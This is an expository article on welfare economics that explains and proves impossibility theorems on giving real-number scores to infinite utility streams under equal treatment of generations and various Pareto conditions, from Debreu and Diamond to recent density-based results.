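# Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero on the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams

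## Ranking endless futures, and why a ranking may have no numbers

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, proved that no rule can score endless futures with real numbers if it treats all generations equally and gives a higher score whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses. This holds even if each generation's life can go only well or badly.

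The theorem belongs to welfare economics, the study of when one state of society is better than another. Economists use endless futures because some decisions, such as how much a nation should save or what it should do about the climate, have no natural end date, and a calculation that stopped in any given year would leave out everyone born later. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) describes their simple model, in which generations follow one another and each lives for exactly one period. A single number represents each generation's average well-being. The population stays constant, and the model does not include how well-being is distributed among people alive at the same time.

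### Orders and functions

A utility stream is an infinite sequence x = (x1, x2, x3, ...), where xn is the utility of generation n. The domain Y is the set of utility levels that any one generation can have, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, or just 0 and 1. Y always has at least two members, because with only one there would be a single stream and nothing to rank.

A social welfare order ranks all the streams. It is complete, meaning that for any two streams it ranks one at least as high as the other, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A social welfare function W gives every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams.

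A function W that gives each stream a real-number score also ranks the streams. The ranking is complete because, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and it is transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive. W represents a given order if W(x) ≥ W(y) holds exactly when x is at least as good as y. Only the order of the scores matters, so a social welfare function doesn't have to measure how much better one future is than another. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, point out that if u represents a ranking, then so does 3u − 7 or any other increasing transformation of u.

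A finite set of alternatives can always be given numbers that match its ranking. The worst alternatives get 1, the worst of those remaining get 2, and so on until none are left. With infinitely many alternatives, this procedure may never start, because there may be no worst one, and even if it starts it may never finish. Other methods often work, but for some rankings no method does.

### How a ranking runs out of real numbers

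Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, because the row decides and the column only breaks ties. The formula 50r − c + 1, where r is the row and c the column, represents the visitor's ranking.

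We can now replace the seats with all pairs of real numbers between 0 and 1. The pair with the larger first number ranks higher, and the second number breaks ties, so (0.3, 0.1) beats (0.2, 0.9), which beats (0.2, 0.8). This order is complete and transitive, but no function represents it. Osborne and Rubinstein credit the result to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. The proof goes as follows.

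Suppose some function u represents the order. For any first number t, the pair (t, 1) beats (t, 0), so u(t, 1) is larger than u(t, 0), and the real numbers between these two scores form an interval. If s is larger than t, every pair that begins with s beats every pair that begins with t, so the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for t, and no two intervals overlap.

Every interval on the number line contains a rational number (a fraction), so we can choose one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of t get different fractions. But the fractions are countable, meaning they fit into a list with a first member, a second, a third and so on. Georg Cantor showed that the real numbers between 0 and 1 do not fit into any list, because for any list of decimals, one can write a new decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the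 second entry in its second digit, and so on. There are more values of t than fractions, so u cannot exist.

On the square, each value of t needs its own stretch of the number line, with some width, and the line has room for only countably many separate stretches. The number of alternatives alone doesn't cause the trouble, because the real numbers from 0 to 1, in their usual order, are just as numerous, and each can serve as its own score.

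Debreu also found the general condition. As Gorno and Monteiro (2025) state it in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, a complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a numerical function exactly when there is a countable set of alternatives such that, whenever x beats y, some member of the set lies between them or ties with one of them. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, use a similar set to build scores. They list benchmarks d1, d2, d3, ... so that whenever x beats y, some benchmark is no better than x but strictly better than y. An alternative's score includes 1/2 if it is at least as good as d1, another 1/4 if it is at least as good as d2, another 1/8 for d3, and so on. If x beats y, x's score includes every amount in y's score and at least one more. The method fails on the unit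 square because no list includes a benchmark for every such pair.

### Equal treatment and Strong Pareto

The usual way to put a number on an endless future is to discount, giving each later generation a smaller weight so that the weighted sum stays finite. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming that the community goes on for ever. He declined to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, a practice he called "ethically indefensible" and attributed to a weak imagination.

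He departed from this later in the same article, where he allowed a constant discount rate. His example is a rate at which utility counts for half as much if it comes a hundred years later, and a quarter as much if it comes two hundred years later. Without a discount, the total enjoyment of an endless future is normally infinite, so he took the highest rate of enjoyment that the community could reach or approach, named it Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. This works for plans that approach Bliss fast enough to keep the total shortfall finite, but it gives no finite score to the rest.

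The choice of discount rate matters a great deal in practice. Lauwers reproduces figures for a dollar invested today to benefit people 200 years from now. The investment has to return about 16 dollars to be worth making at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and about 206 dollars at 2.7 percent.

Later writers turned Ramsey's objection into a formal condition called finite anonymity, under which swapping the utilities of two generations leaves a stream exactly as good as before. Repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many generations. The stream (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), in which only the first generation does well, is therefore exactly as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), in which only the second does. Discounting violates the condition. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first stream scores 1/2 and the second scores 1/4.

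Finite anonymity applies only to rearrangements that leave everyone after some date in place. A stream that repeats the block 1, 0, 0, 0 forever and one that repeats 1, 1, 1, 0 both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so an infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. A condition that covered all rearrangements would therefore make them equally good, even though in every block two generations do better in the second stream and none does worse. Finite anonymity avoids this clash, but it also implies nothing about (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), which differ at every date.

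Dubey and Laguzzi describe the field as a trade-off between equity and efficiency. The standard condition for equity is finite anonymity, and for efficiency economists use some version of the Pareto principle. Under the most demanding version, Strong Pareto, one stream is better than another if at least one generation gains and none loses. So (1, 1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), because the second generation gains and the others are unaffected.

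Together, Strong Pareto and finite anonymity rank some pairs of streams that neither condition ranks alone. One such pair is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...). Strong Pareto does not apply directly, because the first generation is worse off in the stream with two ones. But swapping generations 1 and 3 in that stream gives (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ...), which is equally good by finite anonymity and better than (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) by Strong Pareto. Economists call the ranking that results from all such comparisons the Suppes–Sen grading principle. It is incomplete, since it leaves pairs such as (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) unranked, but every order that meets both conditions must rank the remaining pairs the same way it does.

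If there were a last generation, we could score a stream by adding up its utilities. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the generations, and it rises whenever any of them gains. With endless generations the sum fails, because (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) both add up to infinity although the first generation is worse off in the second stream. Each condition is still easy to meet by itself. On streams of zeros and ones, the discounted sum satisfies Strong Pareto, and a function that gives every stream the same score satisfies finite anonymity, though it is useless for ranking. But nobody had a function that satisfied both.

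### The theorems of 1965 and 2003

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no social welfare order on streams of utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies finite anonymity, Strong Pareto and continuity together. Adding continuity to the other two conditions therefore rules out the order itself, not only a function representing it. Continuity requires that if a sequence of streams closes in on a stream x, and each of them is at least as good as some fixed stream y, then x is also at least as good as y, and likewise for "at most as good". According to Lauwers, Diamond attributed the result to Yaari.

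The argument depends on what "closes in" means. Suppose first that two streams count as close if they agree over a long opening stretch. Then the streams (1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, ...) and so on close in on the stream of zeros, because the single 1 comes later and later. By finite anonymity all these streams are equally good, so by continuity the stream of zeros is at least as good as any of them, which contradicts Strong Pareto. The proof is short, but its notion of distance builds in a good deal of impatience, since whatever happens late enough hardly counts.

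Diamond's theorem uses a fairer measure, the largest gap between two streams in any one period. By this measure, the stream with a single 1 stays equally far from the stream of zeros however late the 1 comes, so the short argument no longer works. This makes the theorem harder to prove and more interesting, but continuity is still a weak point. Lauwers calls it rather technical compared with the other two conditions, and manipulable, because changing the measure of distance changes which orders are continuous. For example, any two different streams of zeros and ones are exactly 1 apart by Diamond's measure, so none can get gradually closer to another. Every order on these streams is therefore continuous, and the condition rules nothing out. Someone who wanted to keep both equal treatment and Strong Pareto could fairly have blamed the contradiction on continuity.

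Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, ruled out that reply. Their first theorem shows that, on any domain with two or more utility levels, no social welfare function satisfies both finite anonymity and Strong Pareto. In place of continuity, they require only that real numbers represent the ranking, and the function assigning those numbers may be discontinuous. On Diamond's domain their theorem implies his because, as Lauwers notes, a real-valued function can represent any complete, strongly Paretian order that is continuous in Diamond's sense.

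Their conclusion applies only to functions. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had already proved in 1980 that complete orders satisfying both conditions exist. Such an order cannot be represented by numerical scores, for the same kind of reason as on the unit square. Basu and Mitra coded each real number between 0 and 1 as a stream of zeros and ones, so that a function meeting both conditions would need a separate interval for each number. Gorno and Monteiro have since made the connection exact. A function satisfies finite anonymity and Strong Pareto if and only if it preserves every comparison made under the Suppes–Sen principle, and no such function exists precisely because that principle does not meet their extension of Debreu's condition to incomplete rankings.

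With continuity no longer assumed, the next condition to be questioned was Strong Pareto. Crespo and colleagues thought it "too strict economically", because the welfare of a society with infinitely many generations should not depend on the utility of just one of them. An obvious reply is that a gain that harms nobody looks like an improvement however many other people there are. Still, the objection is to the most demanding part of Strong Pareto, its sensitivity to a single generation, which Basu and Mitra's first theorem assumes. The theorem therefore left open whether a numerical score would be possible if only gains to infinitely many generations had to raise it.

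## The Infinite Pareto principle and the proof of impossibility

Crespo and colleagues based the idea that one generation might not matter on a model of markets. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) wanted to describe perfect competition, in which no single trader can influence prices. With finitely many traders, each has some influence, however small, so Aumann replaced them with a continuum, like the points on a line. Totals then become integrals, and changing a function at one point doesn't change its integral. Crespo and colleagues argued that in a society with infinitely many generations, the welfare of any one of them is negligible in the same way. They thought this preserved Ramsey's refusal to treat some generations as more important than others.

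The analogy with Aumann's model is loose. Points on a line have no length, yet together they make up a segment that does. Generations form a list, and if each has zero weight, the weights add up to zero. Aumann's model would also ignore any group of traders that can be listed, even an infinite one. So it supports the idea that finitely many generations might not count, but not that infinitely many always must. Petri (2018), in *Asymptotic properties of welfare relations*, uses a weaker condition, that the score rise when the generations that gain make up a positive share of the whole future.

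A more serious worry is that a generation consists of people, and a gain to them doesn't become worthless because others will live later. Crespo and colleagues wrote that a gain benefits society as a whole only if infinitely many generations enjoy it, but the condition they use is weaker than this claim. It leaves open how the score changes when only finitely many generations gain, so a function that rewards every such gain can also satisfy it. Someone who rejects the analogy with markets can therefore still accept the condition, and the impossibility theorem applies to the functions that person would favour.

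Basu and Mitra had already tried a weaker requirement than Strong Pareto. Their second theorem, for utilities between 0 and 1, replaces it with their Dominance axiom, which covers gains to finitely many generations and gains to all of them, but not a change that benefits every second generation forever and leaves the rest as they were. The axiom still requires a higher score when a single generation gains, which is the part of Strong Pareto that Crespo and colleagues objected to. Basu and Mitra used the axiom to show how little their impossibility result needed, and did not recommend so weak a condition themselves.

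### Between Strong and Weak Pareto

A social welfare function W satisfies Infinite Pareto if W(x) > W(y) whenever xn ≥ yn for every generation n and xn > yn for infinitely many n. So (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) must score higher than the stream of zeros, and so must a stream in which only generations 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on get more than 0. The stream (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) may score higher than the stream of zeros, the same, or lower, because only one generation gains.

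Any function that satisfies Strong Pareto also satisfies Infinite Pareto, because a gain to infinitely many generations is a gain to at least one. Any function that satisfies Infinite Pareto also satisfies Weak Pareto, which applies only when every generation gains. Crespo and colleagues give two functions that show neither converse holds.

Their first function is a weighted sum that leaves out generation 1:

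W(x) = arctan(x2)/4 + arctan(x3)/8 + arctan(x4)/16 + ...

The arctangent rises with utility but never exceeds about 1.57, so the sum stays finite even if utilities grow without limit. The score rises if infinitely many generations gain, because at least one of them comes after the first, but it stays the same if only the first generation gains. The function therefore satisfies Infinite Pareto but not Strong Pareto. It is a slightly odd illustration of the motive, since it ignores only the first generation and responds to a gain by any other. It also violates finite anonymity, because later generations have smaller weights.

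The other function scores a stream by its infimum, the largest number that no generation's utility falls below. Economists associate this with John Rawls, who wanted to judge societies by how their worst-off members fare. Crespo and colleagues restrict the domain to utility levels that have a lower bound and do not cluster around any point, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every stream then has a worst-off generation, and if all generations gain, the lowest level rises. The infimum therefore satisfies Weak Pareto. It also satisfies finite anonymity, because it doesn't depend on the order of the generations. But (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) both score 0, which violates Infinite Pareto.

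The restriction on the domain is necessary here. If utilities could take any value between 0 and 1, the domain would include the streams (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, ...). Every generation is better off in the first stream, yet both have infimum 0.

Equal treatment is therefore compatible with Weak Pareto on at least some domains, but Basu and Mitra had shown that it is incompatible with Strong Pareto on every domain. Infinite Pareto lies between the two in strength, and Crespo and colleagues proved that it is also incompatible with equal treatment on every domain.

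### The proof

We need only consider streams of zeros and ones. If the domain contains more utility levels, we can pick any two and call the lower one 0 and the higher one 1. A function that satisfied finite anonymity and Infinite Pareto on all streams would also satisfy them on the streams that use only these two levels.

Suppose that W is such a function. The proof begins with a coding from the mathematician Wacław Sierpiński, which Basu and Mitra had also used. Let q1, q2, q3, ... be a list of all the fractions strictly between 0 and 1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, define a stream i(r) by giving generation n utility 1 if qn < r, and 0 otherwise. The fractions serve only as labels for the generations, with no economic meaning, and are chosen so that a larger r yields a better stream.

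For any two numbers r < s, every generation that has a 1 in i(r) also has a 1 in i(s). Infinitely many generations have fractions that are at least r but less than s, and these have a 0 in i(r) and a 1 in i(s). By Infinite Pareto, W(i(r)) < W(i(s)), so the score of i(r) increases with r.

The next step is to show that this score jumps at every r. Choose a decreasing sequence of fractions z1, z2, z3, ... that are all greater than r and converge to r. Let i(r)⁺ be the same stream as i(r), except that the generations whose fractions are in this sequence have a 1 instead of a 0. Infinitely many generations gain and none loses, so W(i(r)) < W(i(r)⁺).

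The next step is to compare i(r)⁺ with i(s), where s is any number greater than r. Because the z's converge to r, only finitely many of them, say k, are at least as large as s. The k generations with these fractions are the only ones that do better in i(r)⁺ than in i(s). Infinitely many generations do better in i(s), namely those whose fractions lie between r and s and are not in the sequence.

Pick k of the generations that do better in i(s), and in that stream swap their utilities with those of the k generations that do worse. The rearranged stream has a 1 wherever i(r)⁺ has one, and infinitely many others besides. By Infinite Pareto, it scores higher than i(r)⁺. By finite anonymity, its score is the same as that of i(s). Therefore

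W(i(r)) < W(i(r)⁺) < W(i(s)).

The stream i(r)⁺ does not depend on s. However close s is to r, the score of i(s) is above the fixed number W(i(r)⁺), which is above the score of i(r). So the score jumps at r, skipping the interval between W(i(r)) and W(i(r)⁺). The same happens at every r between 0 and 1, and the skipped intervals do not overlap. There are uncountably many values of r, but the number line can contain only countably many non-overlapping intervals, as in Debreu's proof about pairs of numbers, so W cannot exist.

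A worked example shows what the swap does. List the fractions by denominator, as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and so on, and take r = 0.45 and s = 0.7. For the decreasing sequence, let zj = 0.45 + 0.3/j, which begins with 3/4, 3/5 and 11/20 and reaches 1/2 at the sixth step. The first nine generations then have these utilities:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
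| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| i(r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| i(r)⁺ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| i(s) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| i(s) after the swap | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The only member of the sequence that is at least 0.7 is 3/4, so generation 5 is the only generation that does better in i(r)⁺ than in i(s). Generation 3, whose fraction is 2/3, does better in i(s). Swapping the utilities of generations 3 and 5 in i(s) makes its first nine entries match those of i(r)⁺. The two streams next differ at generation 15, whose fraction is 4/7, where the rearranged stream has a 1 and i(r)⁺ has a 0. The same difference occurs at infinitely many later generations. If s were 0.46 instead of 0.7, thirty generations would do better in i(r)⁺ and thirty swaps would be needed, but the number is finite for every s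 above r.

Basu and Mitra's proof uses the same coding but changes only a single 0 in i(r) to a 1. This makes the comparison with i(s) easier because at most one generation is out of place, but only Strong Pareto guarantees that the change raises the score. Crespo and colleagues had to change infinitely many zeros for Infinite Pareto to apply, while leaving only finitely many generations out of place, because finite anonymity permits only finite rearrangements. They did both by changing the zeros belonging to a sequence of fractions that closes in on r. If they had changed every zero belonging to a fraction between r and 1, infinitely many generations would have been out of place for every s.

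Basu and Mitra's first theorem now follows as a special case, because any function that satisfies Strong Pareto also satisfies Infinite Pareto. The more general theorem also creates a difficulty for the motive behind it. Suppose we take negligibility literally and require that a change to one generation never alter the score. Swapping two generations' utilities amounts to two such changes, so it wouldn't alter the score either, and finite anonymity follows without a separate appeal to fairness. Therefore no social welfare function can treat every single generation as negligible and still give a higher score whenever infinitely many generations gain and none loses.

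### Weakening equal treatment

Finite anonymity requires exact ties in score, while Pareto principles concern strict improvements. Crespo and colleagues considered whether this mismatch causes the conflict, and whether a function could exist if equal treatment did not require ties.

They started from Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007). Zame's version of equal treatment requires that if x is strictly better than y, it remains strictly better after any rearrangement of finitely many generations in either stream. For a complete and transitive order, this is equivalent to finite anonymity. Suppose the order ranked x strictly above a rearranged copy x′. Rearranging both streams turns x into x′ and x′ into x, so x′ would also have to rank strictly above x, which is impossible. The order must therefore rank the two equally. Greinecker and Nielsen confirm the equivalence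 in a correction of the same title, which refutes one of Zame's other results.

Crespo and colleagues weakened Zame's requirement by applying it to fewer comparisons. Under their weak equity, a strict preference must hold after rearrangement only if it comes from the Pareto principle. With Infinite Pareto, this means that if infinitely many generations do better in x than in y and none does worse, W must score every finite rearrangement of x above every finite rearrangement of y. Weak equity allows W to score (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) slightly above (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), because Infinite Pareto does not rank these streams or any rearrangements of them. W can therefore slightly favor earlier generations, as long as this never outweighs a gain to infinitely many.

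Even so, no social welfare function satisfies both weak equity and Infinite Pareto. The proof depends on a lemma about streams with two utility levels: if y is higher than x for infinitely many generations and lower for only finitely many, then W(y) > W(x).

To prove the lemma, let k be the number of generations with a 1 in x and a 0 in y. Choose k of the generations with a 0 in x and a 1 in y, and swap the two groups' utilities in x. The rearranged x agrees with y for all 2k of these generations. Elsewhere y is never lower, and it is still higher infinitely often, so Infinite Pareto ranks y strictly above the rearranged x. By weak equity, the strict preference remains when we undo the rearrangement, so W(y) > W(x). The proof never requires two streams to have equal scores.

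The theorem follows almost immediately from the streams in the earlier proof. The stream i(r)⁺ is higher than i(r) infinitely often and never lower. For any s greater than r, i(s) is higher than i(r)⁺ infinitely often and lower only finitely often. The lemma therefore gives W(i(r)) < W(i(r)⁺) < W(i(s)), and the score again jumps at every r.

The lemma is itself a strong ethical principle. If the first million generations fall from 1 to 0 and every second generation after them rises from 0 to 1, the change must count as an improvement, and the same would hold if a billion generations lost. In a 2007 working paper, Crespo and colleagues had adopted this rule directly as an axiom called "infinite quasi-Pareto". They acknowledged that it is quite different from a Pareto principle, because it can favour a change that harms someone, and they noticed that it already contains a weak form of equal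 treatment. The 2009 article shows that, on two-level streams, the rule is equivalent to weak equity and Infinite Pareto together.

With more than two levels, the lemma no longer holds in general. For example, (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) is higher than (100, 0, 0, 0, ...) for every generation except the first, but no finite rearrangement removes the 100, so the two conditions do not determine which stream is better. The welfare function is still impossible, because a contradiction on two levels rules it out on any larger domain.

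Discounting shows how a familiar function fails. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, let

x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ...) and y = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).

In y, generations 4, 6, 8 and so on gain and nobody loses. The discounted sum is 1/2 for x and 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/64 + 1/256 + ... = 7/12 for y, so y ranks higher. Swapping the first and third entries of y gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), whose sum is 1/8 + 1/12 = 5/24, less than half that of x. Moving one unit of utility two generations later has reversed a preference based on gains to infinitely many generations, so discounting violates weak equity as well as finite anonymity.

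A lower discount rate does not help. The weights must still add up to a finite number, so the generations after some date together have less than half the first generation's weight. We can start the infinitely many gains after that date and move the first generation's 1 to a generation that also has less than half the first's weight. The rearranged stream then scores below x, as before, although at a rate of one or two percent a year the gains would have to start much later.

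## How much must be given up before a welfare function exists

In their 2007 working paper, Crespo and colleagues asked whether a weaker principle than theirs would also rule out a welfare function. To find out, later economists kept finite anonymity and relaxed the Pareto condition step by step until a welfare function existed. Under some of the weaker conditions, whether a function exists depends on the domain.

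Petri argued for a condition weaker than Infinite Pareto. If generations 10, 100, 1000 and so on gain and everyone else stays the same, Infinite Pareto requires a higher score, even though the gaps between beneficiaries grow without limit. Petri doubted that such rare improvements make a society clearly better off. Weak Pareto avoids this problem, but Petri considered it too weak because it does not apply even when every second generation gains. Petri's own condition therefore depends on the share of generations that gain.

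One reply to the objection is that infinitely many generations gain and none loses, and that those who gain seem rare only because of when they live. Rearranging infinitely many generations could put the same beneficiaries in every second position. But the weaker conditions are worth studying whether or not Petri is right, because an impossibility proved from a weaker condition rules out more functions.

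### Lower and upper density

Take a set S of generations, count how many of the first n generations belong to it, and divide by n. The share may settle down as n grows, or it may keep moving up and down. The lower density of S is the lowest value that the share keeps returning to, or coming arbitrarily close to, and the upper density is the highest. In symbols,

lower density = lim inf |S ∩ {1, ..., n}| / n

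upper density = lim sup |S ∩ {1, ..., n}| / n

as n goes to infinity. If the two are equal, their common value is the asymptotic density of S.

The set containing every second generation has density 1/2. The generations numbered 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have density 0, because they include only six of the first million generations and nine of the first billion.

To construct a set whose upper and lower densities differ, we can divide the generations into blocks that end at the factorials 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720 and so on. Block 4 then consists of generations 7 to 24, and block 5 of generations 25 to 120. Block n contains a share 1 − 1/n of all generations up to its end. Let S consist of the even-numbered blocks. It contains 19 of the first 24 generations, 19 of the first 120, 619 of the first 720, and 619 of the first 5,040. These shares are about 79, 16, 86 and 12 percent. They keep alternating,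 with the high values approaching 100 percent and the low values approaching 0, so S has upper density 1 and lower density 0.

Adding or removing finitely many generations changes neither density, so these measures fit well with finite anonymity, which also permits only finite changes.

### Upper density is not enough

Upper-density Pareto requires a higher score when no generation loses and the generations that gain have positive upper density. It doesn't apply to Petri's powers of ten. Even so, in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) proved that no social welfare function on any domain satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity. Their proof uses only gains whose upper density is 1, the largest possible value. The impossibility therefore survives further weakening, which answers the 2007 question.

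The proof adapts the streams of the 2009 proof by giving every generation in the nth factorial block the utility that generation n had in i(r), which is 1 if the nth fraction is less than r and 0 otherwise. The improved stream i(r)⁺ now changes infinitely many whole blocks of zeros to ones, instead of infinitely many single zeros. By the end of each changed block n, at least a share 1 − 1/n of all generations so far have gained, so the gains have upper density 1 and the score must rise.

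As in the 2009 proof, the comparison with i(s), where s is larger than r, needs only finitely many swaps, because finitely many blocks are out of place and each has finitely many members. In the earlier example with r = 0.45 and s = 0.7, one swap between generations 5 and 3 was enough. Now all 96 generations of block 5 do better in i(r)⁺. Block 3 has only four members to swap with, so the other 92 swaps must use block 15, the next block in which i(s) does better, which has more than a trillion members. Infinitely many later blocks remain untouched, and the remaining gains still have upper density 1, so the score again jumps at every r.

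In all these comparisons, infinitely many blocks contain no gains. At the end of any such block n, at most 1/n of the generations so far have gained, so the lower density of the gains is 0. Dubey and colleagues point this out to show that upper-density Pareto is strictly stronger than a condition based on lower density. For the same reason, their proof doesn't apply to the weaker condition.

### Long-run averages

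Lower-density Pareto requires a higher score when no generation loses and the generations that gain have positive lower density, so that from some date on they always make up at least some fixed share of the generations so far. Petri proved that a function satisfying this condition and finite anonymity exists if and only if the domain is finite. The function is the lowest long-run value of the average utility:

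W(x) = lim inf (x1 + x2 + ... + xn) / n.

Swapping two generations leaves the running total unchanged once both have lived, so W satisfies finite anonymity. To check the Pareto condition, let ε be the smallest gap between any two utility levels. A finite domain with at least two levels has such a gap, and it is greater than 0. If no generation does worse in x than in y, then for every n

average of x up to n ≥ average of y up to n + ε × (share of the first n generations that gain).

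If the gains have lower density d, then W(x) ≥ W(y) + εd. Since ε and d are both positive, the score rises.

The streams (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) both score 1/2. Repeating 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 1/4, and repeating 1, 1, 1, 0 gives 3/4. But a stream with ones only at the powers of ten scores 0, the same as the stream of zeros. So does a stream in which the first billion generations have 1 and the rest have 0. A stream with ones only in the even-numbered factorial blocks also scores 0, even though its running average repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1, because W depends only on the average's low points.

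With infinitely many levels there may be no smallest gap. In (1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ...) each generation is below 1, so changing the stream to (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) benefits everyone. Yet the long-run average is 1 in both, because the gains shrink towards zero. Petri also considered a version that excludes such cases by requiring all the gains that count to exceed some common amount, however small. The long-run average satisfies this version on every bounded domain, including all the numbers from 0 to 1, because the common amount can replace ε in the proof. On unbounded domains no function satisfies it together with finite anonymity.

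### Gains to almost everyone

Suppose the score has to rise only when a certain share of generations gains and nobody loses. Raising that share from any positive number to 1 doesn't add any domains on which a welfare function exists. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, tested the extreme case, in which the generations that gain must have density 1. All generations except 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on form such a set. On finite domains, the long-run average satisfies this condition because it satisfies lower-density Pareto, which implies it. On infinite domains, there is still no welfare function.

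Their proof uses streams in which utility climbs without end. Let the levels be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider

x = (1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, 6, 7, ...).

Generations 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on have level 1, and the others climb one step at a time. Now let generation 1 join the climbers. It takes the first step, and each later climber moves up by one:

z = (2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, ...).

Moving one generation from one group to the other benefits every generation except 2, 6, 24 and so on. The generations that gain have density 1, so z must score higher than x.

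Dubey and colleagues derive a contradiction by making the groups depend on a real number r. Generation n! stays at level 1 if the nth fraction is at least r and climbs otherwise. For each r, letting one more generation climb raises the score. Any larger number s lets infinitely many more generations climb, so the stream for s is eventually at least one step ahead of the stream for r with one extra climber. Some early generations may do worse under s, but a finite rearrangement corrects this. The score therefore jumps at every r, as in the 2009 proof.

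The result covers every infinite set of utility values, including the whole numbers and 1, 1/2, 1/3, .... Any such set contains a sequence that rises forever or one that falls forever, and similar arguments work for both. The result does not apply to a scale with finitely many levels, even a million. Rounding utilities on a bounded scale leaves finitely many levels, but gains too small to change the rounded figure then no longer count.

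### When the order of the levels matters

In 2021 Dubey and colleagues left open what happens if a welfare function has to rise only when all but finitely many generations gain and none loses. Dubey and Laguzzi call this condition Almost Weak Pareto. In October 2026 they settled the question by proving that a function satisfying it and finite anonymity exists if and only if the domain contains no copy of the ordered integers.

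A copy of the integers is a set of levels arranged like ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., with no lowest member, no highest member, and a next level above and below each one. The levels don't have to be whole numbers or equally spaced. For instance,

..., 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, ...

is a copy that lies entirely between 0 and 1. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... contain no copy, since every set of them has a lowest member. A domain can also have endless sequences in both directions without containing a copy. Dubey and Laguzzi give an example in which the levels 0, 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, ... rise towards 1/2 from below, and 1, 5/6, 3/4, 7/10, ... fall towards 1/2 from above. Any collection of these levels has a lowest member if it includes some from the lower half, and a highest member otherwise. Both domains have infinitely many levels between 0 and 1, but only the first contains a copy.

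The climbing streams explain why this matters. In the density-one proof, the generations at level 1 did not gain, and it was enough that they were rare. For them to gain too, they need levels that fall without end, which a copy of the integers provides. Label the levels ..., −2, −1, 1, 2, ..., and let the even-numbered generations climb while the odd-numbered ones descend:

(−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, ...).

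If generation 1 joins the climbers, the stream becomes

(1, 2, −1, 3, −2, 4, ...),

and every generation is one level higher. So even Weak Pareto requires a higher score. Dividing the generations into climbers and descenders according to a real number r, as before, produces a jump at every r, with finite rearrangements wherever some early generations have not gained. Ram Sewak Dubey and Tapan Mitra had proved in 2011 that this is the exact boundary for Weak Pareto. On the numbers from 0 to 1, the domain that Diamond used, no function satisfies finite anonymity and even this weakest condition, under which everyone has to gain.

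On domains without a copy, Dubey and Mitra used a mix of the lowest and highest levels in a stream:

W(x) = α × infimum of x + (1 − α) × supremum of x,

where α is a fixed number strictly between 0 and 1, and the supremum is the smallest number that no generation's utility exceeds. If the domain is unbounded, an increasing function first squeezes it into the space between 0 and 1. Since W ignores the order of the generations, it satisfies finite anonymity.

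To see that it satisfies Weak Pareto, suppose that every generation is better off in x than in y. If x has a worst-off generation, that generation is even worse off in y, so the infimum is higher in x. If y has a best-off generation, that generation is even better off in x, so the supremum is higher in x. Weak Pareto could therefore fail only if x has no lowest level, y has no highest, and the two streams share the same infimum and supremum. In that case, the levels in x include a sequence that falls forever towards the infimum, and those in y include one that rises forever towards the supremum. Joining the two would give a copy of the integers, which the domain doesn't contain.

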